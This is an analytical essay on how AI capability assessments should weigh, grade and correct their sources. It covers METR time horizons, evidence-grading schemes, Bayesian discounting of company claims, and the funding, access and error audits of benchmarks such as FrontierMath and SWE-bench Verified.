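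The range also leaves out METR's fastest figure, 89 days. The panel may have had a good reason to omit it, since a line through two years of models rests on fewer points and one unusual model can tilt it. But a reader who sees only "four to seven months" will assume that the range covers everything METR found.

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) describes a fix that lowered METR's own time horizons for recent models by up to 20%. The January table gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, which a 20% cut would reduce to 256. The effect on the doubling time is much smaller. If the cut grew steadily from nothing for the models of early 2024 to 20% for the newest, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 93. An assessment that quoted the 320 minutes needs a correction, but the change hardly affects one that quoted the doubling time.

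The most serious omission from the panel's sentence is probably the success rate. "Can accomplish" suggests a dependable ability, but METR's horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's January table lists a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which was released six months before that report. Both can be true because, with an illustrative *β* of 0.8, a model with a 214-minute horizon reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 38 minutes. A minister who read one report and then the other could easily conclude that AI had improved sevenfold in a few months.

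The panel adds that, at this rate, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, or two working days, so "weeks" is an extrapolation beyond the measured range. The extrapolation is modest, since getting from 16 hours to a 40-hour working week takes 1.3 doublings, or about five months at the panel's faster rate and nine at the slower. "Soon" is reasonable at either rate, provided that the trend continues and a 50% success rate is enough.

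A version with the missing details would read, "METR estimates that the length of software tasks that leading models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and roughly every three months among models released since 2024." At 43 words, it may be too long for an executive summary, but a numbered note could include all of it and the March correction.

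### Correcting errors after publication

The IPCC adopted a written procedure for handling mistakes in May 2011, the year after the glacier affair became public. Annex 3 of its procedures limits this process to errors of fact or accuracy that the authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote. Nobody can use it to add findings that appeared after the literature cut-off, or to reopen a disagreement about interpretation.

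Anyone can report an error to the IPCC's secretariat, which logs it and passes it to the current co-chairs of the working group concerned. Unless the co-chairs and the group's bureau, its elected leadership, agree that the claim needs no action, they ask the chapter's lead authors about it. If these authors accept that they made a mistake, they draft an erratum, and the bureau approves it. For errors beyond the authors' expertise, the co-chairs and bureau appoint a review team with at least two outsiders.

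If authors defend a sentence that others think is wrong, they must explain in writing why it is right, and a small review group considers their explanation. If the group disagrees with them and the two sides cannot agree on a correction, the IPCC's chair appoints an independent committee of at least three experts who worked on neither the old assessment nor the current one. If the dispute remains unresolved, the IPCC posts the alleged error as a "Contested Erratum" and explains that the parties could not resolve it.

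The IPCC's process is thorough but slow. It allows two months to appoint the first group, two for its answer, two to appoint the committee and two for its conclusions, so a disputed error can take eight months before anyone drafts the final wording. Before posting an erratum, the co-chairs must also consider whether it affects the summary for policymakers. If it does, the correction needs approval from the full panel of governments or, to save time, from its executive committee. Eight months rarely matters much in climate science, but by METR's measurements, leading AI models could double their time horizon at least once in that period.

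The IPCC's definition of error also excludes numbers that an assessor copied correctly but that were later corrected in the source, a gap that matters more for AI. If Bengio and colleagues had quoted one of METR's horizons from autumn 2025, METR's March 2026 fix would have come after their cut-off, so it would have counted as new information and the IPCC's procedure would not have applied. The United Nations panel published in July 2026 and could have taken the fix into account.

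American intelligence agencies must act when a source changes. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020) requires an agency that changes or withdraws a report to notify everyone who received the original, explain why, and tell them what to do. The notice must begin with a standard term. For instance, a "substantive revision" changes the content without withdrawing the report, while a "substantive recall" withdraws it because of serious doubts about its accuracy, source or analysis. Agencies may no longer title their notices "burn notice" or "fabrication notice".

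When an agency revises a report, each of the other agencies that relied on it must be able to identify quickly which of its own products repeat or build on that report, and must promptly warn the people who received them. Readers can check a shared database to see whether a report still stands, and ODNI has published a data format for the notices so that software can process them. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the agencies follow these rules, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* page states that the policies are under review.

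AI developers and the people who cite them have no shared system for flagging corrections, so anyone citing a source must first notice that it has changed. METR published its correction openly, but a company can replace a system card or reword a product page at the same address without telling anyone. A reader who follows the link a year later will then find the new text under the old citation. Preprints are safer in this respect because the servers keep earlier versions.

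The *International AI Safety Report* is exposed to silent edits of this kind. Its references for Midjourney's image generator, ByteDance's Doubao, Project Mariner and Manus point to live company pages and give only a year, with no access date or archived copy. Directive 206 requires an access date when the posting date is unknown, and it requires analysts to keep a record of any source that may change. They must keep the record for at least one year, but if a report's judgments cover a stated period, they must keep it for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. The organisers of an AI assessment could do the same by saving each web page on the day an author cites it. Copyright might prevent them from publishing some copies, but they could still keep those copies to check alleged errors, as the IPCC's secretariat does with unpublished sources.

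The two AI assessments mostly rely on the next edition to correct errors. Bengio and colleagues include updates since the previous report in each section and provide an address for enquiries, but their account of the process ends once the writers have addressed reviewers' comments. The United Nations panel accepts that any snapshot of the field "requires a commitment to revision". Neither group explains how a reader of the old text would learn that a particular sentence no longer holds.

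An update can hide a correction. METR published the 89-day figure in January, but the panel's first version left it out and gave a range of "four to seven" months. If the next version changes the range to "three to seven months" without explanation, a reader could conclude that AI progress had sped up since July. A one-line note beside the new number, with the date of METR's measurement and the reason for the change, would prevent that misunderstanding.

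## How much weight a source deserves

An assessor who has admitted a source and recorded its origin still has to decide how far it should change her mind. Intelligence officers, doctors, librarians and climate scientists each have a system for grading evidence, and these systems can give the same claim different grades. Suppose Halden announces that its new model scored 74% on a biology test about what goes wrong in laboratory experiments. The pass mark is 70%. Halden's own staff wrote the questions and have not published them.

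### The Admiralty code

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the oldest of these systems during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. Each report gets a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its information. The table paraphrases a copy of NATO's January 2003 standard that Dragos made for an online forum. That standard has since been replaced.

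| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by a source that is certainly separate |
| B | Successful before, with some doubt in this case | 2 | Likely given earlier reports, though nobody can guarantee that the sources are independent |
| C | Used occasionally, deserves some confidence | 3 | Unconfirmed, but fits the known pattern |
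| D | Unreliable more often than not | 4 | Tends to conflict with the known pattern |
| E | Deserves no confidence | 5 | Contradicts earlier reports or clearly breaks the pattern |
| F | Never used before | 6 | Nothing to compare it with |

F and 6 mean "unknown", so they are not the worst grades. Officers must judge the letter and the number independently, so a report can be graded A5 (a trusted source with an improbable story) or E1 (an unreliable source with a confirmed story).

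The definitions allow two officers to grade Halden's announcement differently. One might choose C3, because Halden's earlier 62% figure was correct, though narrower than it sounded, and a pass would fit the general progress of AI models. Another could choose F6, because Halden has never reported on biology before and nobody outside the company has seen the questions.

### GRADE, AACODS and the IPCC's confidence scale

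Many writers of medical guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They take all the evidence on one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and rate its certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies usually start at low.

Assessors then lower the rating for any of five reasons: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, conflicting results, indirect evidence (for instance, from a different kind of patient), imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. Assessors can raise the rating if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

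GRADE has no starting level for a company's test of its own model. If an assessor treats Halden's test as an observational study, it starts at low certainty. She would lower the rating once because Halden scored its own test, and again because answering questions is only indirect evidence of laboratory skill. The first reduction already takes it to very low, the bottom of the scale.

That may be too harsh on the score itself. Randomisation matters in medicine because patients who choose a drug may differ from those who don't, and that problem doesn't arise when a model takes a fixed test. But an assessor who wants to know whether the model would help a novice in a laboratory needs a comparison with novices who work without it, and then GRADE's preference for randomised trials makes sense.

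Jess Tyndall, a librarian at Flinders University in Australia, published the AACODS checklist for grey literature in 2010. The letters stand for authority, accuracy, coverage, objectivity, date and significance. Under each heading, the assessor answers short questions, such as whether the author has relevant expertise, whether the document explains its method, and whether it states its limits. AACODS has no weights and no total score, so two people can agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to use the document. Halden would do well on date and significance and reasonably well on authority. It would do badly on accuracy, because readers can't check the method, and on objectivity, because the company sells the model.

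The IPCC grades findings rather than documents. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence generally rises with both ratings, but the guidance has no formula for combining them, so authors use their judgement. Under the same guidance, confidence should not be read as a probability, for which the IPCC has separate terms such as "very likely".

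Halden's announcement is limited evidence, and agreement is hard to judge with only one source. An IPCC author would probably choose low confidence, or report "limited evidence" without a confidence level.

### Epoch AI's labels for training compute

Epoch AI labels its estimates of training computation by how far off they might be. Its staff often have to infer how much computation went into training a model because the developer has not published the figure. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines three labels. A "Confident" record is accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 30. By May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the staff had redefined the labels in terms of 90% confidence intervals. Taken together, the two sources mean that about nine in ten "Confident" figures should be within a factor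 of 3 of the truth.

If the hardware is known, the basic calculation multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the training time. Suppose Halden used 10,000 chips for 90 days, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and achieved 40% of that peak. The total is about 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Any of these inputs may be a guess. Epoch AI's *Estimation* says that for more speculative estimates, staff may assume the type of chip from the institution and the year. They can often guess the number format used in training, which affects the chip's peak speed.

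The conclusion a reader can draw sometimes depends on the confidence label. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If Halden's estimate is labeled "Confident", the range is about 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 9.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so the model is probably above the threshold. If it is labeled "Likely", the range starts at 3.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the model could be on either side.

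Epoch's labels don't suit the biology claim, because a score of 74% that is accurate within a factor of 3 could be anything from 25% to 100%. But they are useful for AI assessments because someone can later prove them wrong. If Halden published its true training figure, readers could check whether it fell inside the range, whereas nobody can easily check a rating of "C" or "low confidence".

### Where the grades disagree

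The last column of this table assumes that an institute runs Halden's questions on the model itself and also gets a pass.

| System | What goes in | Halden's announcement | After the institute's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admiralty code | The source's record; fit with other information | C3 | The number rises to 2, or to 1 if the officer considers the institute fully separate |
| GRADE | Type of study, five reasons to lower, three to raise | Very low | Still very low, because the evidence is still indirect |
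| AACODS | Answers under six headings | Mixed, with no total | Better on accuracy and objectivity, still no total |
| IPCC scale | Amount and quality of evidence; agreement | Limited evidence, low confidence | More evidence and high agreement; low or medium confidence |
| Epoch's labels | How well staff can pin down a number | Not applicable | Not applicable |

"Possibly true" and "very low certainty" are compatible judgments about Halden. The first comes from the Admiralty number, which indicates whether the report fits what officers already know. The second is a GRADE rating, which means that the truth could easily differ a lot from the estimate, not that the estimate is probably wrong. An AI assessment that used either phrase without defining it would mislead many readers.

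The second test's result can raise a report to the top of the Admiralty scale, but the GRADE rating stays the same until somebody tests the skill more directly. The Admiralty grade therefore depends heavily on whether the officer correctly judges that two sources are separate. If she mistakes a newspaper's copy of the announcement for confirmation, she will wrongly raise the report from a 3 to a 1.

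### Whether graders use the scales as intended

The Admiralty code is one of the few grading systems whose use researchers have checked. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from a US Army field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had ratings, and 87% of the ratings were matched pairs (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6). If officers had spread their ratings evenly over all 36 combinations, 17% would have been matched pairs.

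Some matching is reasonable, because good sources tend to supply true information. But B2 alone accounted for 74% of the ratings, so a reader could usually guess the grade. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel suggested in 2019 that B2 is a safe choice for the grader, since it makes the report sound valuable without sounding overconfident. Experts rating their confidence in AI findings could overuse "medium" in the same way.

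In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared ratings given by officers taking an intelligence course with the instructors' answers. The officers differed from the instructors on reliability about one time in seven and on accuracy (the Army's word for credibility) about half the time. A flow diagram that led the officers through simple questions did not help.

Samet then tested how 37 Army captains interpreted the grades. The captains were near the end of their intelligence training, and 21 had used the scales before. They did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, each captain saw a reliability rating without the accuracy rating and estimated how likely each accuracy rating was, then did the reverse. Ten captains treated the two scales as independent, as the Army's manual required. The other 27 expected more reliable sources to provide more accurate information. When asked directly,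 24 captains said that they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

He also asked the captains how likely an event was if a report of it had a given grade. They ranked the grades in much the same order, with an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs of captains, but their estimates varied widely. For a report from a "fairly reliable" source with no accuracy rating, one captain put the chance at 40% and another at 80%. Estimates for the accuracy rating "possibly true", shown alone, had the same range. The average estimate for a C3 was 60%.

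The true spread may be wider, because Samet excluded another 12 officers who attended both sessions but gave incoherent answers. Even among the remaining 37, about a third of the choices between two reports did not clearly follow from the probabilities the same captain had assigned to those reports in another task.

More recent work leaves the cause of the inconsistency less clear. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) had small groups of intelligence analysts (57 people in all) judge some of the same grades twice. The analysts seemed to contradict themselves more when the letter and number clashed, as in A5 or E1, than when they matched, as in A1 or E5. But the measure of error favoured answers near 0 or 100, which matched grades tend to attract. In a later reanalysis with a measure that mildly penalised extreme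 answers, matched grades had the highest average error (0.30) and moderately mismatched ones such as A3 had the lowest (0.20).

A 2025 follow-up with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public again found the lowest error for moderately mismatched grades. The wording of the question also mattered. The analysts rated an E1 report as more likely to be accurate than an A5, but they rated the A5 as more trustworthy, even though both questions were about the information. Members of the public also found the A5 more trustworthy, but their accuracy ratings showed no clear difference. An assessment body that asks its experts how "trustworthy" a finding is may therefore learn mostly what they think of the source.

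Reformers have proposed two remedies. Samet suggested a single number for the chance that a report is true, based on everything known, including the source's record. Of his captains, 21 favoured a single scale and 16 did not. The other remedy is to replace grades with descriptions. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) gives a formal procedure for sorting messages into descriptive categories. A related proposal has nine categories, each pairing a type of source (honest, imprecise or dishonest) with a type of content (true, indeterminate or false).

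A single number is easier to use but hard to revise. If an assessor learns next year that Halden paid the institute, she can't remove the institute's contribution from an "80%" unless she kept a record of each source's contribution and the rule for combining them.

### Combining sources with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is that rule. In its odds form, it is

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

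Here *H* is the claim and *E* is a new piece of evidence. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, or how likely the assessor thought the claim was before seeing the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Their product is the posterior odds.

Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that Halden's model has the laboratory knowledge Halden claims. She thinks Halden would announce a pass with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.45 if it were false. A pass announcement is therefore twice as likely if the claim is true, so hearing one moves her odds to 2 to 1 and raises her belief from 50% to 67%.

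The company's interest affects the second of these probabilities. Suppose the test is short, and a model with the knowledge passes 54% of the time while one without it passes 18% of the time. If Halden ran the test once and always published the result, a pass would have a ratio of 3. But if Halden can run it up to three times and announce any pass, the chances of an announcement rise to about 90% and 45%, and the ratio falls to 2. The pass is then weaker evidence even though nobody has lied, and a reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell.

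By the same figures, silence is also evidence. A company with a capable model would stay silent with probability 0.1, and a company without one would do so with probability 0.55. If everyone knows Halden ran the test and it says nothing, the assessor's belief that it has a capable model should fall from 50% to about 15%.

Now suppose an independent group writes its own questions and also gets a pass, a result ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 20 to 1, or a probability of 95%. If the group had reused Halden's questions, a flaw in them could have produced both passes, so the second pass would be weaker evidence. If it were only twice as probable when the claim is true, the probability would rise to only 80%.

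Three newspapers then repeat the announcement. They would have repeated it whether or not the claim was true, so each article has a ratio of 1 and should not change the reader's belief. A reader who mistakes the articles for separate evidence and gives each a ratio of 2 will raise the odds from 2 to 1 after the announcement to 16 to 1, or 94%, which is nearly the confidence that the real replication justifies. This is circular reporting, in which several sources repeat one original claim and make it look independently confirmed.

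The prior also matters a lot. An assessor who initially gave the claim a 10% chance of being true should raise that to 18% after the announcement and 69% after the independent replication. Two careful people can therefore read the same sources and disagree, so an assessment would help its readers by stating its authors' priors.

These probabilities are guesses. Nobody knows that Halden would announce a false pass 45% of the time, and a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. An assessor can partly address this by trying a range of values. If the announcement's likelihood ratio is anywhere from 1.2 to 5, even prior odds lead to a belief between 55% and 83%, so the announcement alone does not settle the matter. She could also improve her guesses over time by recording how often a company's announcements held up.

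Bayes' rule also suggests a way to use the Admiralty code. The Army's manual defined accuracy as the probability that a reported fact is true given all other available information, which is close to a prior. The source's reliability then determines the likelihood ratio. On this reading, the manual was right to separate the two judgements, but an officer who receives a report rated C3 also needs a way to combine them.

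### Statements against interest

Sources sometimes report things that go against their own interests. American courts admit some of these statements despite the rule against hearsay when the person who made them cannot testify, on the theory that people seldom invent things that hurt them.

Under Bayes' rule, such a statement is strong evidence because a source would be unlikely to make it if it were false. Suppose a pass on the biology test obliges Halden to add expensive safeguards and delay the launch. The company might then announce a true pass half the time and a false one 5% of the time. That ratio of 10 means an announcement would raise the probability of a pass from 50% to 91%. Halden is less likely than before to announce a pass, whether true or false, but an announcement is much better evidence. Silence would be weak reassurance, lowering the probability only to 34%, because a company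 with a dangerous model would often keep quiet.

But if investors and customers take the warning as a sign of a capable model, Halden might announce a false pass 25% of the time, and the ratio falls back to 2. The developers that added safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 gave something up to do so, which makes their statements more credible than a warning alone, but the sacrifice may have been small compared with the publicity.

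An assessor should therefore ask what the company gave up by making the statement and whether it had a choice. A company sacrifices little by issuing a warning that a regulator would have required anyway. A sincere statement can also be wrong. For example, Halden may really fear its model, but only because the model did well on a biology test that was too easy.

### Whether discounting a source is an ad hominem

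Someone at Halden might object that a result is true or false whoever reports it, so giving it less weight because a company published it looks like an ad hominem, the fallacy of rejecting a claim because of who made it.

The objection is right about arguments that readers can check. If Halden published its questions, the model's answers and the logs of every run, an assessor could mark the test herself, and most of the reason for the discount would disappear. But she cannot see the test behind the announcement, so she has to trust Halden's account of it. Halden's honesty and competence are then part of the evidence, as a witness's are in court. *Credibility Models*, a paper on combining intelligence reports, treats a source's objectivity, competence and veracity as unknowns in the calculation. In its models, a successful ad hominem attack on a source can legitimately weaken the source's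 report.

Discounting becomes a fallacy when an assessor treats an uninformative claim as evidence that the claim is false. If Halden would announce a pass whether or not the model passed, its announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change her belief. A claim should make her less confident that it is true only if the source is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true.

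People seem to find it difficult to discount an unreliable source's report without treating it as evidence against the claim. Samet's captains gave a "possibly true" report a 61% chance when they knew nothing about the source, 74% when they were told it was completely reliable, and 40% when they were told it was unreliable. If 61% was their prior, they treated the unreliable source's report as evidence against the event, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.4. They may instead have assumed an average source when they were told nothing, in which case part of the drop is reasonable. But an assessor who concludes that a claim is probably false because it comes from the company has made this mistake.

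Assessors also risk double counting. The 0.45 in the example already allows for repeated runs, so an assessor who uses it should not mark Halden down again for failing to disclose the number of attempts. She should also discount results that serve the company's interest more than results that go against it. A company that wants high scores has little reason to invent a low one, so Halden's report of a failed test would deserve more belief than its report of a pass.

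The discount should also apply to everyone else with a stake in the result. An institute whose grants depend on alarming findings benefits if Halden's model passes the biology test, and a professor who has argued for years that such models understand nothing benefits if it fails. An assessor who discounts only companies can be accused of ad hominem reasoning, because she is judging sources by their type rather than by how they would behave if the claim were false.

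## Benchmarks whose questions are not public

Halden's biology test is a private benchmark, meaning its owner withholds some or all of the questions from the public. Owners usually do this to avoid contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, so a published question can get into the training data without anyone trying to cheat.

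Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a 200-question test without having seen them before. If it memorized the answers to 40 of the questions during training, it will score 60%, because it will get those 40 right and half of the other 160. A reader would mistake the extra ten points for ability.

ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a perfect score on it. Because these old flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on it, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may explain part of the lower scores, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and outsiders can't easily check because the new test is internal to OpenAI.

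When a benchmark's questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. If a fifth of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 80%, and readers will think it fails one question in five. Outsiders also can't judge whether the questions are relevant. Halden's questions could be about rescuing a failed experiment or about facts from a first-year textbook, and readers couldn't tell which from the 74%.

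### Who sees the questions, runs the test and publishes the score

People use "private" for three arrangements that give outsiders quite different protection.

| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who can run the test | Who publishes the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal company test | The company and its contractors | The company | The company, if it wants to |
| Private test run by an outside body | The body, the question writers, and anyone the body has agreed to show them to | The body, and anyone who holds both questions and answers | The body, within its contracts; a developer with access may publish too |
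| Public test with a hidden part | Everyone sees the public part; only the keeper sees the rest | Anyone can run the public part; the keeper runs the hidden part | Anyone for the public part; the keeper for the rest |

OpenAI's announcement includes results from several internal tests. On "Internal Data Science Tasks", Astra scored 40.9% and Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scored 34.7%. OpenAI controls the questions, the marking and the decision to publish, so readers have to take the comparison on trust.

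If a benchmark's public and hidden parts are equally difficult and a model does much better on the public part, it has probably seen those questions before. When an outside body keeps a whole test private, protection against such exposure depends on contracts that readers may know nothing about, as happened with FrontierMath.

### FrontierMath's funding and access

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI released in November 2024. Software marks the answers. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that more than 60 mathematicians contributed and that the leading models of the time solved under 2% of the problems. The original 300 problems come in three tiers, from hard undergraduate work to the exploratory research of an early doctoral student. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, with 50 research-level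 problems.

The mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems signed confidentiality agreements and were not allowed to discuss the problems by email or write them up in common online tools, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Many of them did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for a planned hold-out set whose answers Epoch AI would keep from the company.

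The public learned this in two stages. On 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, a new version of the FrontierMath paper thanked the company for its "support", which four earlier versions had not mentioned. The facts about ownership and access came out only in January, amid criticism that Meyer reported in the Fortune article *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (2025). An assessor who cited FrontierMath in early December could not have learned from the paper who funded the benchmark, and one who cited it at New Year could have learned about the funder but not the access.

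Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch and got an answer shortly before the o3 announcement. Its accounts of what it could tell the mathematicians differ slightly. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote in a comment under the LessWrong post that the contract prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access. In its later statement, Epoch AI said the contract did not prevent it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if Epoch AI was allowed to say that the sponsor was an AI company but not to name it.

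Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Commenters wanted the agreement in writing, and some pointed out that a developer could benefit from the problems without training on them, by testing many experimental models on FrontierMath and keeping whichever design changes raised the score.

### What the hold-out set could show

Epoch AI's answer to these doubts was the hold-out set. Besiroglu's comment mentioned it as a safeguard, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that his team was still developing it. Epoch AI planned to include 50 problems and give OpenAI the problem statements without the solutions.

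The economist Paul Romer thought this did not address the concern. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that a proper test would use problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen in advance. A company that has the problems but not the solutions can pay mathematicians to solve them, though each would take an expert hours or days. Withholding the solutions therefore makes cheating more expensive without ruling it out.

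Epoch AI later moved closer to Romer's position. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how many of the problems and solutions used in scoring OpenAI had. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 problems and the solutions to 237. In Tier 4, it had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 problems, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20.

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest, as one would expect if access to the solutions had helped. On Tier 4, the corresponding figures were 25% and 55%. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant.

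The check is too weak to clear OpenAI, though. With only 53 solutions held out in Tiers 1–3, a 95% interval for the ten-point difference runs from about −5 to 25 points, so the results are consistent with anything from no advantage to a large one. Epoch AI would have needed to hold out roughly 160 solutions for a ten-point difference to be significant. The Tier 4 result is more reassuring, because OpenAI had never seen the problems on which its model did best. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar earlier result. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in two runs, and five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen.

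### The two scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI claimed that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Glazer believed the figure but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on the hold-out set. On 18 April 2025, after OpenAI released o3, Epoch AI published its own result of about 10%.

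Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems, since an early version of the set had 180 problems and Epoch AI used 290. The difference in problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 had been among the original 180, the score on those would have been only 16%.

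The model was also different. *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it had "tuned" the released o3 for speed. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, but the higher one became the headline.

These facts do not establish whether OpenAI used its access improperly. An assessor writing in late December 2024 should have recorded that OpenAI ran the test, that it had supported the test's creation, that the public could not yet use the model, and that nobody outside OpenAI had repeated the result. She should also have listed OpenAI's access to the answers as unknown. By May 2025, she needed to cite both o3 scores, 25% and 10%, each with its model version and number of problems.

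### The 2026 audit

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI added a notice to its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the organisation believed most of the flags were right. By the time the corrected set came out on 12 June, the share had risen to 42%.

QbitAI reports that the audit began because OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems, and mathematicians reviewed each one. OpenAI's access as sponsor, which had caused the scandal, thus also helped expose the errors, while other developers could see only that their models had lost points.

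Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the counts.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% |

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Assessments that used the old scores to compare models were therefore probably safe, but those that used them to say how much mathematics AI could do were not. GPT-5.4 Pro's old score on Tiers 1–3 was 50%, but only 57% of those problems were sound. If a model could not get credit on any of the others, GPT-5.4 Pro was already close to the highest possible score. The real ceiling was perhaps a little higher, because models may still have been able to get credit on some flawed problems.

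The search method may have missed errors that inflate scores. If the two models mostly flagged problems where they disagreed with the official answer, they would have overlooked any problem where they made the same mistake as its author.

An assessor could not have found these errors herself, but she could have noted that no outsider had checked the answers, and she could have recorded the benchmark's version number. Epoch AI numbered its releases and logged changes, including a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process per problem (November 2025) and repairs to two Tier 4 problems (January 2026). With the version number, she could have worked out in June which of her sentences to recheck.

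### The September 2026 scores

OpenAI's announcement gives Astra's Tier 4 score as 98% in the text and 97.6% in the table, which is the same score rounded differently. Epoch AI scores models only on the private problems, and Tier 4 has 41 of those, so Astra evidently missed one. With so few problems, each is worth 2.4 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 87% to nearly 100%.

Small differences between reports are also easier to understand as numbers of problems solved than as percentages. QbitAI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, which corresponds to 37 problems. OpenAI's table has 87.8%, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports 88% from Epoch AI, both of which correspond to 36 problems.

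The announcement does not make clear who ran the test. OpenAI says it ran its evaluations of GPT models in its own research environment or through its public interface, and that each score is the highest across effort levels. But if Epoch AI still withholds the solutions to some Tier 4 problems, OpenAI could not have marked the whole set alone. Epoch AI probably marked at least part of it, which would make the score more credible, and OpenAI could have clarified this in one sentence.

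On 12 September QbitAI reported that Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI considered the tier saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched 14 months earlier. This means only that some model has solved each problem on some attempt, which is easier than solving them all in one run. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across the two.

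An assessor citing the September score should have recorded the corrected version of the test, 40 of 41 problems, the best effort setting, and OpenAI's funding and partial access. She should also have limited her claim to performance on that test. Astra solved two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, a newer set that mathematicians had not solved.

### SWE-bench Verified, where anyone can read the questions

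Public questions can still be flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a public test in which models repair faults in real software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it, covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that rejected correct repairs.

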